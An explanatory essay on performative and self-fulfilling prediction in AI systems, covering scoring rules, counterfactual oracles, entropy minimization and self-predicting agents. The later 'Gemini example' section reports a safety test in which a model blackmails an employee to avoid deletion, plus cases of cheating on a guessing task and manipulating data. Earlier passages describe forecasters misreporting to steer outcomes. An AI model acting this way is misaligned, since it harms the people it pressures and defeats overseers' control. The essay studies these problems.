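| 0.1 | 0.613 | 0.601 | 0.2399 |
| 0.3 | 0.675 | 0.623 | 0.2378 |
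| 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 0.2000 |

A forecaster with little influence on what it forecasts gains almost nothing by misreporting. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the loss curves steeply enough around its minimum and doesn't change too sharply when the data change, every stable forecast is close to every optimal one, and the maximum distance between them shrinks as the influence weakens. They also prove that retraining settles on a single stable forecast if the influence is weak enough relative to the shape of the loss.

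Retraining doesn't always settle. In another of their examples, the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise. No stable forecast exists, so the retrained model alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

Machine learning researchers often treat the optimal forecast as the goal. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that stable models can be far from optimal, and develops algorithms that minimize the loss while accounting for the model's effects on the data. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) explains that a stable forecaster does well in hindsight on the data it produced, whereas an optimal one does well compared with how other forecasts would have done on the data they would have produced. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that in general neither property implies the other.

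Minimizing the loss this way makes sense when the loss measures something people want to reduce, such as the money a bank loses on bad loans. It makes much less sense when the loss measures only how predictable the outcome was, because the forecaster can then lower its loss by making outcomes more predictable, whether or not anyone benefits.

### The Parable of Predict-O-Matic

Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about a company building a machine to answer any question about the future. An intern objects that the machine can't be a passive observer once everybody consults it. If it predicts that stocks will rise, people will buy and prices will go up, and a predicted fall would come true in the same way. The boss replies that the machine is impartial and that people can react however they like. But the intern points out that several different forecasts would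 each come true if the machine announced them. The machine has to choose one, and its choice determines which of them comes true.

The story later compares the machine's learning process to a prediction market, in which a trader can profit by betting on an unlikely event and then causing it.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Under the formula the paper assumes for their reactions, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be accurate.

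If the newspaper keeps retraining its model, a first forecast of 50% drifts down to 10%, while a first forecast of 70% drifts up to 90%. The chance of a bank run therefore depends on the model's first forecast. The forecasts of 10% and 90% are both accurate and have the same expected squared error, 0.09, so minimizing that error doesn't favour a safe bank over a bank run.

A retrained forecaster can therefore steer events even though its training never rewards it for doing so. Suppose a man tends to do whatever the forecaster predicts. This makes his behaviour slightly more regular, the forecaster learns the regularity, its forecasts become more definite, and he follows them more closely. This can happen without any part of the forecaster searching for self-fulfilling forecasts.

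A more capable machine might look for them deliberately. That depends partly on how the machine represents itself. John Maxwell (2019) argued in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* that by default it would treat itself like any other object in the world.

### Scoring rules and honesty

A scoring rule gives a forecaster a score that depends on the forecast and the outcome. It is strictly proper if a forecaster who can't influence the event gets the best expected score only by reporting what she believes. Squared error and log loss, with their signs reversed, are strictly proper. This guarantee of honest reporting depends on the forecaster's lack of influence. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy listed this assumption in 1956.

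Oesterheld and colleagues asked how much of the guarantee still holds when forecasts affect what they predict. They call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes given that she has made it, so honest forecasts are the stable ones.

The paper first proves that, for any strictly proper scoring rule and any forecast strictly between 0 and 1, there is a situation in which that forecast is the only honest one but a dishonest report scores better. This can happen even if the world dampens the forecaster's influence, as in the worked example.

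Such situations are also the norm. If one draws the forecaster's influence at random from a broad family of smooth functions, an honest report strictly between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being optimal. A tiny misreport barely reduces accuracy, because the loss is flat around the honest forecast, but it changes the outcomes in proportion to its size. Honesty is optimal only if the benefit of changing the outcomes is exactly zero.

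The theorems also limit how dishonest a forecaster has an incentive to be. For squared error with two outcomes, the optimal report differs from the truth by at most the forecaster's influence times the distance between her report and 50%. In the table's third row, the forecaster reports 0.675 and is off by exactly this limit, 0.3 × 0.175, or about 0.05.

If there are only two outcomes and the designer knows a limit on the forecaster's influence, a suitable scoring rule can make the error as small as the designer likes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had also constructed rules that avoid rewarding manipulation in a two-outcome model. But Oesterheld and colleagues prove that high accuracy requires the stakes to differ enormously between probabilities, like paying a human expert millions for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half. An AI trained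 on such a rule might predict badly wherever the stakes were low.

With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. The smallest error bound a designer can guarantee shrinks only in proportion to the forecaster's influence.

To see how large the errors might be, they simulated forecasts over five outcomes with randomly chosen influence. In the 948 runs that finished, the distance between the optimal report and the true probabilities averaged 0.10. These were simple linear models, so the average is weak evidence about real forecasts, but it suggests that the errors needn't be negligible.

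According to *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024), strictly proper scoring rules also reward forecasters for making outcomes more certain, because expected scores are higher when the outcome is closer to certain. One of Hudson's examples is that "a dead human is much more predictable than a live one."

All these theorems assume that the forecaster maximizes its score while accounting for its own influence on the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several other procedures produce honest or nearly honest forecasts, including repeated retraining under suitable conditions and prediction markets in which each trader has little weight. These procedures adjust the forecast while treating the outcomes as given. An AI developer would therefore need to know which training methods ignore a model's influence.

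### Hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested this with small learning systems in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020). Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. The algorithm has an incentive to cause such a shift whenever the shift would improve its performance. The researchers call the incentive hidden if the algorithm behaves as if it weren't there.

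In the first test, a learner had to predict two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best prediction for both was zero. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for one, the other lost all its randomness at the next step. The learner could accept some error now in exchange for an easier task later.

Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent almost never did this. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common method for tuning a model's settings. It trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%. With large populations, the learners often gave the false prediction that made later predictions easier. This is much like the engineer's breeding of hallway predictors, except that Krueger and colleagues only added a common tuning method and kept the same measure of performance.

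In the second test, an agent played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting gained it half a point immediately but lost it a full point on the next step. An agent that always defected averaged −0.5 points per step, and one that always cooperated averaged 0. The algorithm was set to maximize only the immediate reward, so the agent should have defected, and without population-based training it did. With population-based training, agents often cooperated, especially when the populations were large and the intervals short.

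This happened even when selection took place after every step, so looking further ahead can't be the whole explanation. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step and is benefiting from that, so selection on immediate reward favours cooperators. Krueger and colleagues found the same effect when they trained a single agent rather than a population, using Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time. A developer therefore can't rule out such behaviour just by checking that no part of the algorithm looks ahead.

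A remedy called context swapping moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that any benefit from its actions goes to another learner. In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen in ordinary training. The main exception was a population of 10 with selection after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The last experiment simulated a news site that predicted which articles users would click. Seeing an article on a topic made users more interested in that topic, and users who disliked what they saw visited less often. Population-based training improved the predictions faster, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. Among systems with the same accuracy, it caused larger shifts than ordinary training when accuracy was above 60% and smaller shifts when it was below. Context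 swapping didn't work well here, and Krueger and colleagues conclude that other remedies are needed.

These were toy environments, and the news site was designed so that recommendations would change its users under any training method. The experiments show that changing the training method can reward influence even if the performance measure stays the same.

Hudson lists other ways this could happen. A model might search through possible forecasts and choose the one with the best expected score. Or a model trained only on historical data might learn to aim for good scores, then influence outcomes to get them once it is in use. The training data would not reveal this second problem, because the model could not influence outcomes during training.

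### Forecasts that nobody reads

AI safety researchers call an AI that only answers questions an "oracle". This restriction limits what the AI can do, but its answers still have effects. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) lists performativity, in which a prediction changes what it predicts, among the fundamental problems with oracles.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a counterfactual oracle, which is rewarded only for answers that nobody reads. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the oracle's answer from everyone. An automatic process waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule. The rest of the time, people read the answer, but the oracle receives no reward. The reward is

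R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if the system hid the answer and 0 otherwise, and S is the score for answering o when the true value is F. Manipulating readers can't raise this reward, because whenever there are readers the reward is zero. The oracle does best by predicting what would happen if nobody saw its answer.

Suppose that in the worked example the event would happen 40% of the time without a published forecast. A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen in that case, so it would report 0.4. If people then read the report, the event would happen 50% of the time, and the forecast would be 10 percentage points too low.

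Armstrong and O'Rourke's own experiment had the same result. They trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, whose actual profit after a published forecast was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 without a forecast earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero for hidden answers but not for published ones. (For that company, the self-consistent forecast would have been 10.5.)

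*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask an oracle about future risks want predictions that turn out false because someone acted on them. A counterfactual oracle can predict the disaster that would happen if nobody were warned, whereas an oracle that must be right about the actual world has to account for how people respond to its prediction. The paper also describes a variant in which the answers are hidden only in the oracle's model of the future, so nobody has to discard real answers.

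The original design requires an automatic process that can check the answer and that the oracle can't manipulate. If someone asks whether a medical treatment will work, researchers must test the treatment even when the answer is hidden, or the oracle has nothing to predict. People also must not respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle could anticipate this and predict a world shaped by the second oracle's answer.

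Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe an oracle that chooses its answer from a short list that people consider safe. The list limits what the oracle can say, but people do read the answer, so it can still be self-fulfilling. Armstrong and O'Rourke advise against asking questions where naming an unlikely outcome is enough to make it likely.

### Competing forecasters

A decision maker could ask what would happen under each action she might take, instead of hiding a forecast. If the forecasts affect events only through her choice of action, none of them can change what would happen under the action it describes. But the forecaster can still lie to influence her choice.

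Hudson explains this with an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010). Action A gives a good result with probability 0.5, and action B with probability 0.25. The decision maker takes whichever action looks better, and the forecaster's loss is the surprisal of the result. If the forecaster reports both probabilities honestly, the decision maker chooses A, and the forecaster's expected loss is 0.69 nats. If the forecaster reports B honestly but says that A has only a 0.2 chance of success, the decision maker chooses B, and the forecaster's expected loss falls to 0.56 nats because B's result is easier to predict. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this if there is only one forecaster and the decision maker always takes the action that looks best.

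Hudson's solution is to use at least two forecasters and score each by how much it outperforms the others. Suppose one forecaster lies about A and the other is honest. The decision maker believes the more favourable forecast for each action, so she chooses A. The liar's expected loss is 0.92 nats and the honest forecaster's is 0.69, so the liar falls behind by 0.22. Steering her toward a more predictable action would no longer help either forecaster, because it would make prediction easier for both.

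Hudson proves that in every equilibrium of this contest, the decision maker takes the action she would prefer if she knew the truth, and all forecasters are honest about that action. They may still misreport their predictions about actions she doesn't take. Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this, and infers that the right incentives are very unlikely to arise by accident.

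Hudson also tested the idea by training models in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately rewarded influence by letting the gradient pass through each forecast's effect on the decision maker's choice. Without competition, models became more accurate about whichever action the decision maker took but less accurate about the actions overall, and the decision maker's results stopped improving, whereas both accuracy and results kept improving when models competed. Competition also removed manipulation that a model had already learned, and in one version it did so faster than training without a reward for influence.

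The proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, which real forecasters don't. In the experiments, competition between two slightly different predictions from the same model worked even though the predictions disagreed, but this is weaker evidence than a proof. The list of actions must also be detailed enough to cover every choice the forecast might affect. If a decision maker asks only which restaurant she would enjoy, a forecaster can still influence which dish she orders. Hudson shows that she can search a very long list efficiently, but she still has to write a list that detailed.

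### Treating a forecast as an intervention

Bengio and colleagues' proposal for a disinterested predictor leaves the forecast public and separates predicting its effects from deciding what to release. For every number q that the system might release, the predictor estimates how likely the event would be if the system released q. Releasing a forecast thus counts as an intervention, an action from outside whose effects the predictor estimates like those of any other action. A separate program then looks for a number that matches its own estimate:

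q = Q(event | release q)

In the worked example, the predictor would answer 0.3 + 0.5q, and only 0.6 satisfies the condition. The system would release 0.6, with an expected squared error of 0.24, although an exaggerated forecast would reduce the error to 0.20. Bengio and colleagues also want training that never rewards the predictor for the consequences of its answers. Under such training, the predictor would gain nothing by distorting its estimates to get a particular forecast released.

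If several numbers satisfy the condition, the program chooses among them by explicit criteria that people can inspect. For the bank, the criterion could be the lowest risk of a run, so the program would release the 10% forecast. If no number satisfies the condition, the program can release the one that comes closest. In Perdomo and colleagues' alternating example, that number is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 but stays the same.

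This remedy answers the intern's question about who picks the future more directly than the others do, because the designers pick it and have to write down how. That is easy for a bank run, which almost everyone wants to avoid, but would be much harder for an election in which a forecast favouring either candidate would come true.

The rule also requires the predictor to predict accurately how people would react to forecasts that nobody has ever released. If it estimated the event's probability as 0.3 + 0.5q when it was really 0.3 + 0.3q, the system would release 0.6 and the event would happen only 48% of the time. Bengio and colleagues suggest deliberately creating small, harmless cases of performative prediction and adding the results to the training data. It is not yet known how well a predictor would generalize from such cases to financial markets or elections.

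The criteria for choosing among self-consistent forecasts can also lead a system to steer the world to reduce its prediction error, even if nothing in the predictor's training rewarded that. In Bengio and colleagues' example of a moving point, any forecast from 25% to 75% is self-consistent. A program that always released 50% would leave the point to wander at random. But if the designers told it to choose the self-consistent forecast with the lowest expected error, it would always release 25% or 75%, and so steer the point to make its forecasts more accurate.

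## Systems that predict their own outputs

A forecast of a bank run affects the bank only through the people who read it. When a system predicts its own next output and then produces it, the prediction affects the outcome without anyone having to read it. Language models do this when they generate text. A program samples each token from the model's probabilities and adds it to the text, which the model then uses to predict the next token.

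### One loss, two gradients

Suppose a program writes only the words "on" and "off". It gives "on" a probability of q and then writes "on" with exactly that probability. Its expected log loss is

−q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

The loss equals the entropy of the program's own prediction, because the prediction always matches the word frequencies and the divergence is therefore zero. The loss is 0.693 nats when the program gives each word a probability of one half, and zero when it always writes the same word. Self-prediction therefore favours predictable output, but not either word in particular.

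Whether training pushes the program toward certainty depends on what the gradient includes. Suppose q is 0.7, and the training procedure treats a batch of the program's words as fixed text, as if someone else had written them. Raising q by one percentage point lowers the surprisal of each "on" by about 0.0143 nats and raises the surprisal of each "off" by about 0.0333 nats. Since 70% of the words are "on" and 30% are "off", both effects average 0.01 nats, and they cancel. The same happens at any value of q between 0 and 1, because probabilities always sum to one:

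Σ Q(x) ∇ln Q(x) = Σ ∇Q(x) = 0

If the gradient also accounts for a higher q making the program write "on" more often, the slope of the expected loss is ln[(1 − q)/q]. At q = 0.7, raising q by one percentage point lowers the expected loss by about 0.0085 nats, as holding the switch did in the hallway example.

| Probability of "on" | Expected log loss | Slope per percentage point, words treated as fixed | Slope per percentage point, sampling included |
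|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.325 | 0 | +0.0220 |
| 0.3 | 0.611 | 0 | +0.0085 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0 | −0.0085 |
| 0.9 | 0.325 | 0 | −0.0220 |

The program, its words and its loss are the same under both kinds of training, so the loss alone is not enough to tell which kind was used. The program's outputs determine its error in both cases, but only training that includes the sampling favours outputs because they are easy to predict. This is the simplest form of the general question about prediction and action.

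When training includes the sampling, it amplifies the program's initial bias. A program that starts with a 0.51 probability of writing "on" moves toward always writing "on", and one that starts at 0.49 moves toward always writing "off".

Developers can include the sampling by using reinforcement learning, with the logarithm of each output's probability as its reward. If the program writes "on" with probability 0.7 and "off" with probability 0.3, the reward is −0.357 for "on" and −1.204 for "off", and the average is −0.611. The reward for "on" is above average, so the program learns to write it more often.

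### Training on a model's own text

Even if the expected gradient is zero, q can drift, because a finite batch usually doesn't match the probabilities exactly. Suppose the program writes 100 words, sets q to the share that are "on", and repeats. Its q might go from 0.70 to 0.73 and then to 0.69. The expected change at each step is zero, but if q reaches 0 or 1 it stays there, because the program then writes only one of the two words.

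A program that starts at 0.7 takes about 120 rounds on average to end with only "on" or only "off", with a 70% chance of "on" and a 30% chance of "off". Larger batches slow the drift, and with 10,000 words per round it takes about 12,000 rounds. If training had included the sampling, the program would have moved toward "on".

Rare words disappear first. A word with a probability of one in a thousand has about a 90% chance of being absent from a batch of 100 words. Researchers have seen language models lose variety in this way when they train each new model on earlier models' text, and they call this model collapse. Adding new human text to each round of training counteracts it.

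A series of self-trained models can become more predictable even if nothing rewards predictability, so a loss of variety alone is not evidence that the models are optimizing for predictable text.

### Searching for the likeliest text

A system's output can also become more predictable without further training, if the program that picks the tokens looks for likely text instead of sampling at random. One common method, beam search, keeps several of the most likely partial texts at each step and extends them. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, found that such methods produced text that was bland, incoherent or stuck in repetitive loops. Loops are easy to predict because a sentence that has already appeared several times is more likely to appear again.

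*If beam search is the answer, what was the question?* (2020) describes earlier findings that text generators sometimes produced no text at all, and that they performed worse when beam search considered more candidates.

Empty text, the closest thing a text generator has to a dark room, can be more probable than a good sentence. Suppose a model gives a 1% probability to stopping immediately. A good 20-token sentence, with each token at a probability of 0.7, has a total probability of 0.08%. Empty text is then about twelve times as likely as that sentence, although the probability of writing something is 99%.

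Holtzman and colleagues' remedy is nucleus sampling, which draws at random from the most likely tokens that together make up most of the probability. It excludes very unlikely tokens but keeps variety among the rest. These results come from older models, but they show that a model can predict human text well and still produce poor text when a program selects its outputs for low surprisal.

### Rewarding a model for being certain

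Researchers have used this kind of selection in training, and it often helped. Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues trained language models to lower the entropy of their own outputs, without telling them which answers were correct (*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, 2025).

They compared three training methods. The first and simplest directly lowered the entropy of each next-token prediction, using text the model had written. The other two used reinforcement learning. The second method rewarded each text according to the logarithm of its probability, as in the "on" and "off" example. The third rewarded texts in which the model's next-token predictions had low entropy.

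The method's published gradient leaves out the direct effect of sharpening each prediction, so it would be zero on average for a single-token output. In longer texts, the method therefore works by making the model favour tokens that lead to passages where it is more certain what comes next. This is a clear case of training that selects outputs for their effects on later text.

The table shows percentage scores before and after training. The last column gives the results of ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers.

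| Test | Before | Low-entropy training | Reward for correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, average of five mathematics tests | 24.9 | 40.2 to 42.9 | 42.1 to 43.9 |
| Coding model, average of two tests | 22.3 | 22.8 to 27.0 | 25.4 to 27.5 |
| Llama, average of the same mathematics tests | 19.6 | 19.9 to 20.5 | 25.6 |
| Llama, Minerva mathematics test alone | 22.4 | 18.4 to 19.1 | 26.8 |

On mathematics, Qwen improved almost as much as when it was trained with the correct answers. Llama hardly improved on average, and its score on one test fell by three to four points. On a test of predicting individual people's values, a Qwen model improved only from 65.9% to at most 66.3%. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the method works when a model's confidence is a good guide to whether it is right.

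Suppose a model answers ten questions by sampling. On seven of them it gives the right answer a probability of 60%, and on the other three it gives the right answer 30% and one wrong answer 70%. Its expected score is 51%. Training that makes it certain of whichever answer it already favours reduces the entropy of its answers to zero and raises its score to 70%. If the model instead favours the right answer on three questions and a wrong one on seven, with the same probabilities, this training still reduces the entropy to zero but lowers the score from 39% to 30%.

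The experiments also don't show what happens if a model keeps minimizing entropy indefinitely. Agarwal and colleagues stopped their reinforcement learning runs early, based on results on separate validation questions, and used a small penalty for moving away from the original model. For a related method that sharpens predictions without further training, they set a minimum entropy so that the model wouldn't always pick the most likely token. With that limit in place, the method raised a larger Qwen model's score on hard scientific programming problems from 4.6% to 10.7%.

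Other experiments also found large gains. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* minimizes entropy over meanings, so that two wordings of the same answer count as one. This raised a Qwen model's score on mathematics from 33.7% to 51.6%. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* reports substantial gains from about ten training steps on a single question, with no answer provided. The researchers trained a new model on filtered data to make sure it hadn't already seen the test questions.

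But low entropy may not be the whole explanation. In *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance*, Wang describes an experiment in which a small Qwen model improved by 27.4% on a mathematics test after training that only raised its entropy. If raising and lowering entropy can both help, some of the gain probably comes from something both kinds of training change, such as how the model presents its answers. Agarwal and colleagues note that training only to raise entropy eventually makes a model collapse, so the two kinds of training aren't equivalent over longer runs.

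In all these experiments, the researchers chose to reward or penalize entropy, and what a model became certain of depended on its earlier training.

### Agents that predict their own actions

Some theorists have designed agents that predict themselves, starting from AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a reward-seeking agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI, which no real computer could run, considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and plans its actions to get the most reward.

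Self-AIXI, which Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues introduced in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), replaces most of this planning with self-prediction. It chooses an action as follows:

1. For each available action, it predicts what it would observe next.
2. It predicts how it would itself act from then on, based on its past behaviour.
3. It adds up the rewards it expects, giving less weight to later ones.
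4. It takes the action with the highest total.

Suppose pressing a green button gives a reward of 1 and pressing a red button gives 0, and Self-AIXI has learned to predict that it will press red 90% of the time. Self-AIXI still presses green because green gives more reward, and its self-prediction then changes to match. A program that only acted out its predictions would usually press red. If both buttons gave the same reward, Self-AIXI would have no reason to prefer either, however confidently it predicted its own choice.

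Self-prediction matters more when a reward depends on later actions. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 0.3 for resting, or a reward of 1 for a task, but only if it finishes the task. If the agent thinks it has only a 10% chance of finishing, the expected reward from starting is 0.1, so it rests. If it started, it would finish, because finishing brings more reward than stopping. But it never starts, so it never learns that it would finish.

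Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI eventually behaves like AIXI, but the proof depends on strong assumptions, including that the agent gives some initial probability to the way it will actually behave. That behavior depends on the agent's self-predictions, so the assumption is circular. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) addresses this with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) calls some of the original assumptions unjustified and has the agent act at random some of the time. In the resting example, the agent would sometimes start the task by accident and discover that it finishes.

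In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) describe agents that use a single model to predict both their observations and their own actions, whereas Self-AIXI has separate models of itself and its environment. They compare this to a language model that predicts a stream of tokens, some of which are observations and others its own actions.

If an agent uses a single model to predict both itself and the world, its choice can be evidence about the world. Suppose it plays a game against a copy of itself. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. An agent certain that its copy will make the same choice expects 3 points from cooperating and 1 from defecting. Cooperating has the higher expected score whenever the agent thinks the chance of a match is above two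 thirds. Self-prediction changes the agent's action here only because the agent is trying to get points.

Meulemans and colleagues define the value of a future as the expected sum of its rewards, with later rewards discounted. As in Self-AIXI, the rewards are part of what the agent observes. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) connects Self-AIXI to active inference and writes Self-AIXI's objective using two terms, the entropy of the agent's actions and the divergence between its self-model and the optimal policy. The second term depends on reward because the optimal policy is the one that yields the most reward.

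Accurate self-prediction also doesn't guarantee that an agent gets as much reward as it could. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any fixed way of behaving looks optimal to an agent with certain initial beliefs. For example, an agent might always press a left button that gives a reward of 0.5 because it believes that agents press the right button only in worlds that give no reward. The right button would give 1, but the agent never tries it. It predicts its own actions and rewards perfectly, so there is no prediction error to correct the belief. Meulemans and colleagues call such beliefs dogmatic and suggest more active exploration as a remedy, though random exploration can be dangerous.

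*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions together with its observations. According to Meulemans and colleagues, this agent can fail to learn its own behaviour because its planning is too complex for any of the hypotheses it considers to represent.

### Actions as beliefs that make themselves true

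A blog post from July 2026, *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, describes language models as systems that seek to minimize prediction error and have no utility or reward function. It defines an action as a belief that becomes more likely to be true if the system believes it. For example, "I grab that glass of water" is an action because whenever a person believes it, her body carries it out.

The post acknowledges that "I will be hydrated" also becomes more likely when she believes it, although being hydrated is a result and not an action. To exclude such results, it counts only the smallest set of self-fulfilling beliefs that contains everything the system has learned about how its beliefs control its body or tools. That set includes the belief that she will drink but leaves out the belief that she will be hydrated, which follows from it.

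On this account, a goal is a belief that the system considers probable and whose truth depends on the system's actions. For a person, "I will be hydrated" is a goal. "The sun will rise" isn't, because it would happen anyway, and "I will freeze" isn't, because the person considers it unlikely.

This definition describes ordinary, confident action fairly well, but it leaves out goals that someone doesn't expect to reach, such as a child's hope of winning an Olympic medal. The post acknowledges this and suggests that the child is so strongly biased toward the belief "I will win an Olympic medal" that her beliefs about diet and training adapt to it.

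The definition is also too broad. A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster expects to lose, and whether she loses depends on her moves, so under the definition her goal is to lose, not to win. A defender of the post could reply that she has a bias toward winning, but a bias that persists despite the evidence, and that her other beliefs adapt to fit, is very close to a desire.

The account also has to explain why a system adopts one self-fulfilling belief instead of another. "I grab the glass" and "I leave the glass" would both come true if the person believed them, just as "always on" and "always off" both give a self-predictor zero loss. According to the post, systems favour the most coherent picture of the world, and later training and instructions give language models lasting biases. That may be right, but then those biases determine the goals, and prediction error is the same whichever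 goal the system has.

Generating text does not by itself show that a model is minimizing anything. A model that gives "on" a probability of 0.7 and writes it 70% of the time is sampling from its predictions. If it were choosing words to reduce its error, it would write "on" every time.

### The Gemini example

The post's main evidence is the behaviour of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in safety tests. According to the post, Gemini often recognized that a scenario was artificial, but still behaved unethically about a quarter of the time when it thought it was being evaluated. The post argues that a system with stable preferences would want the same outcome in every setting, whereas a predictor works out which story it is in and continues it. In one test, Gemini learned that an employee was about to delete it and drafted an email to blackmail him. It noted that the situation was an AI safety test,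 remarked "This perfectly fits the scenario", and sent the email.

The original report by Google DeepMind's interpretability team supports part of this. The team used another language model to classify how Gemini's reasoning described its situation. Gemini behaved unethically less often than usual when its reasoning described a possible trap or safety test, and more often when it described a puzzle or simulation. These descriptions are therefore at least a good indicator of what Gemini will do, but the team says its results don't show that they cause the behaviour.

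However, stable preferences could produce the same pattern. If Gemini always tries to do what counts as success in the task, it would avoid blackmail in a safety test but attempt it in a puzzle where blackmail looked like the intended solution. Only its belief about the task would differ between the two cases. Consistent with this explanation, *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* finds that Gemini usually acts more safely when it recognizes a test, but sometimes misbehaves because it concludes that it is being tested on its ability to deceive and should pass.

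Gemini's behavior in another Google DeepMind test also looks more like pursuit of success. It had 15 guesses to find a secret number between 1 and 1,024, and the "higher" or "lower" hints were wrong 30% of the time, so honest guessing would usually fail. The instructions prohibited cheating, but Gemini often looked up the answer in a file or otherwise got around the puzzle. Telling it that it could give up reduced the cheating only somewhat. A defender of the post could reply that Gemini was continuing a familiar kind of story about hackers, but they could have explained giving up in the same way.

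The blackmail example is weak evidence for either explanation. Google DeepMind lists it under mixed or confused reasoning and finds it hard to explain as coherent behaviour. In a similar case, Gemini's reasoning identified an ethics test and raised the possibility of a trap, but Gemini then manipulated the data while calling the puzzle clever. The team suggests that Gemini sometimes focuses too much on solving the puzzle. It thinks Gemini's stated reasons are unlikely to be excuses, because calling a test a puzzle wouldn't stop a model from failing it.

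A better experiment would keep the story the same and change only what Gemini believes about the task. If Gemini stopped blackmailing people once it was sure the test rewarded refusal, that would favour the task explanation, unless defenders of the post had said in advance that a predictor would also stop.

Google DeepMind ran the same tests on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and both reliably refused to act unethically. These models also generate text by predicting tokens and received the same stories, so prediction alone can't explain why Gemini behaved differently.

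## Predictors later trained to act

Developers turn a next-token predictor into an agent by training it with rewards and giving it tools, such as a search engine or a command line. Suppose a model can switch the hallway light by writing a command, and its developers want the light on. Each training attempt then goes like this:

1. The model writes some text that includes a command.
2. A program carries out the command and adds the result, such as "the light is on", to the model's input.
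3. The model continues from there and may write more commands.
4. A scoring program gives the finished attempt a reward. The training program then makes the text of above-average attempts more likely and the text of the others less likely.

When a predictor is trained to act, its outputs change its later inputs, and training favours outputs for what they cause. But this training selects for reward, not for low prediction error. If the reward is for turning on a light, a model that leaves the light off and correctly predicts "the light is off" gets no reward.

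### Reward training with a penalty

A model that learns only to maximize reward ends up writing the single text with the highest reward every time, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. This would happen even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly. Researchers have seen models lose variety and fluency in this way in translation, summarization and storytelling. Developers therefore often add a penalty for moving away from the base model:

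J(π) = E[r(x)] − β D(π‖π₀)

Here π₀ is the base model, π is the model in training, r(x) is the reward for the text x, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible model under this objective multiplies each base probability by exp(r/β), then divides by a constant Z so that the probabilities sum to one:

π\*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Solving this for the reward gives r(x) = β ln[π\*(x)/π₀(x)] + β ln Z. Substituting that into the objective cancels the terms in ln π₀ and leaves

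J(π) = β ln Z − β D(π‖π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on the model in training. The divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π\*.

Suppose the base model switches the light on in 10% of attempts, which earns a reward of 1, and does something else in the other 90%, which earns 0. With β at 0.5, the weights are 0.1 × e², or 0.74, for switching the light on and 0.9 for doing something else. The probability of switching it on rises to 0.74/1.64, or 0.45. Always switching it on would earn more reward, but the penalty would be 0.5 × ln 10, or 1.15, which is more than the reward of 1.

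| β | Probability after training, from 0.1 | Probability after training, from one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.000003 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.000007 |
| 0.1 | 0.9996 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | nearly 1 | 0.998 |

The base model's predictions therefore affect what reward training can achieve. With a weak penalty, training makes a fairly common action almost certain, while a very rare one stays rare. An action with a base probability of zero stays at zero regardless of its reward.

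The formula describes an ideal end point. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit penalties often make little difference in practice compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from the base model.

### Inference toward a preferred distribution

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule. Korbak and colleagues treat the base model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and π\* as the posterior. This evidence is the assumption that the model's text is good as measured by the reward, so it gives no information about what people write.

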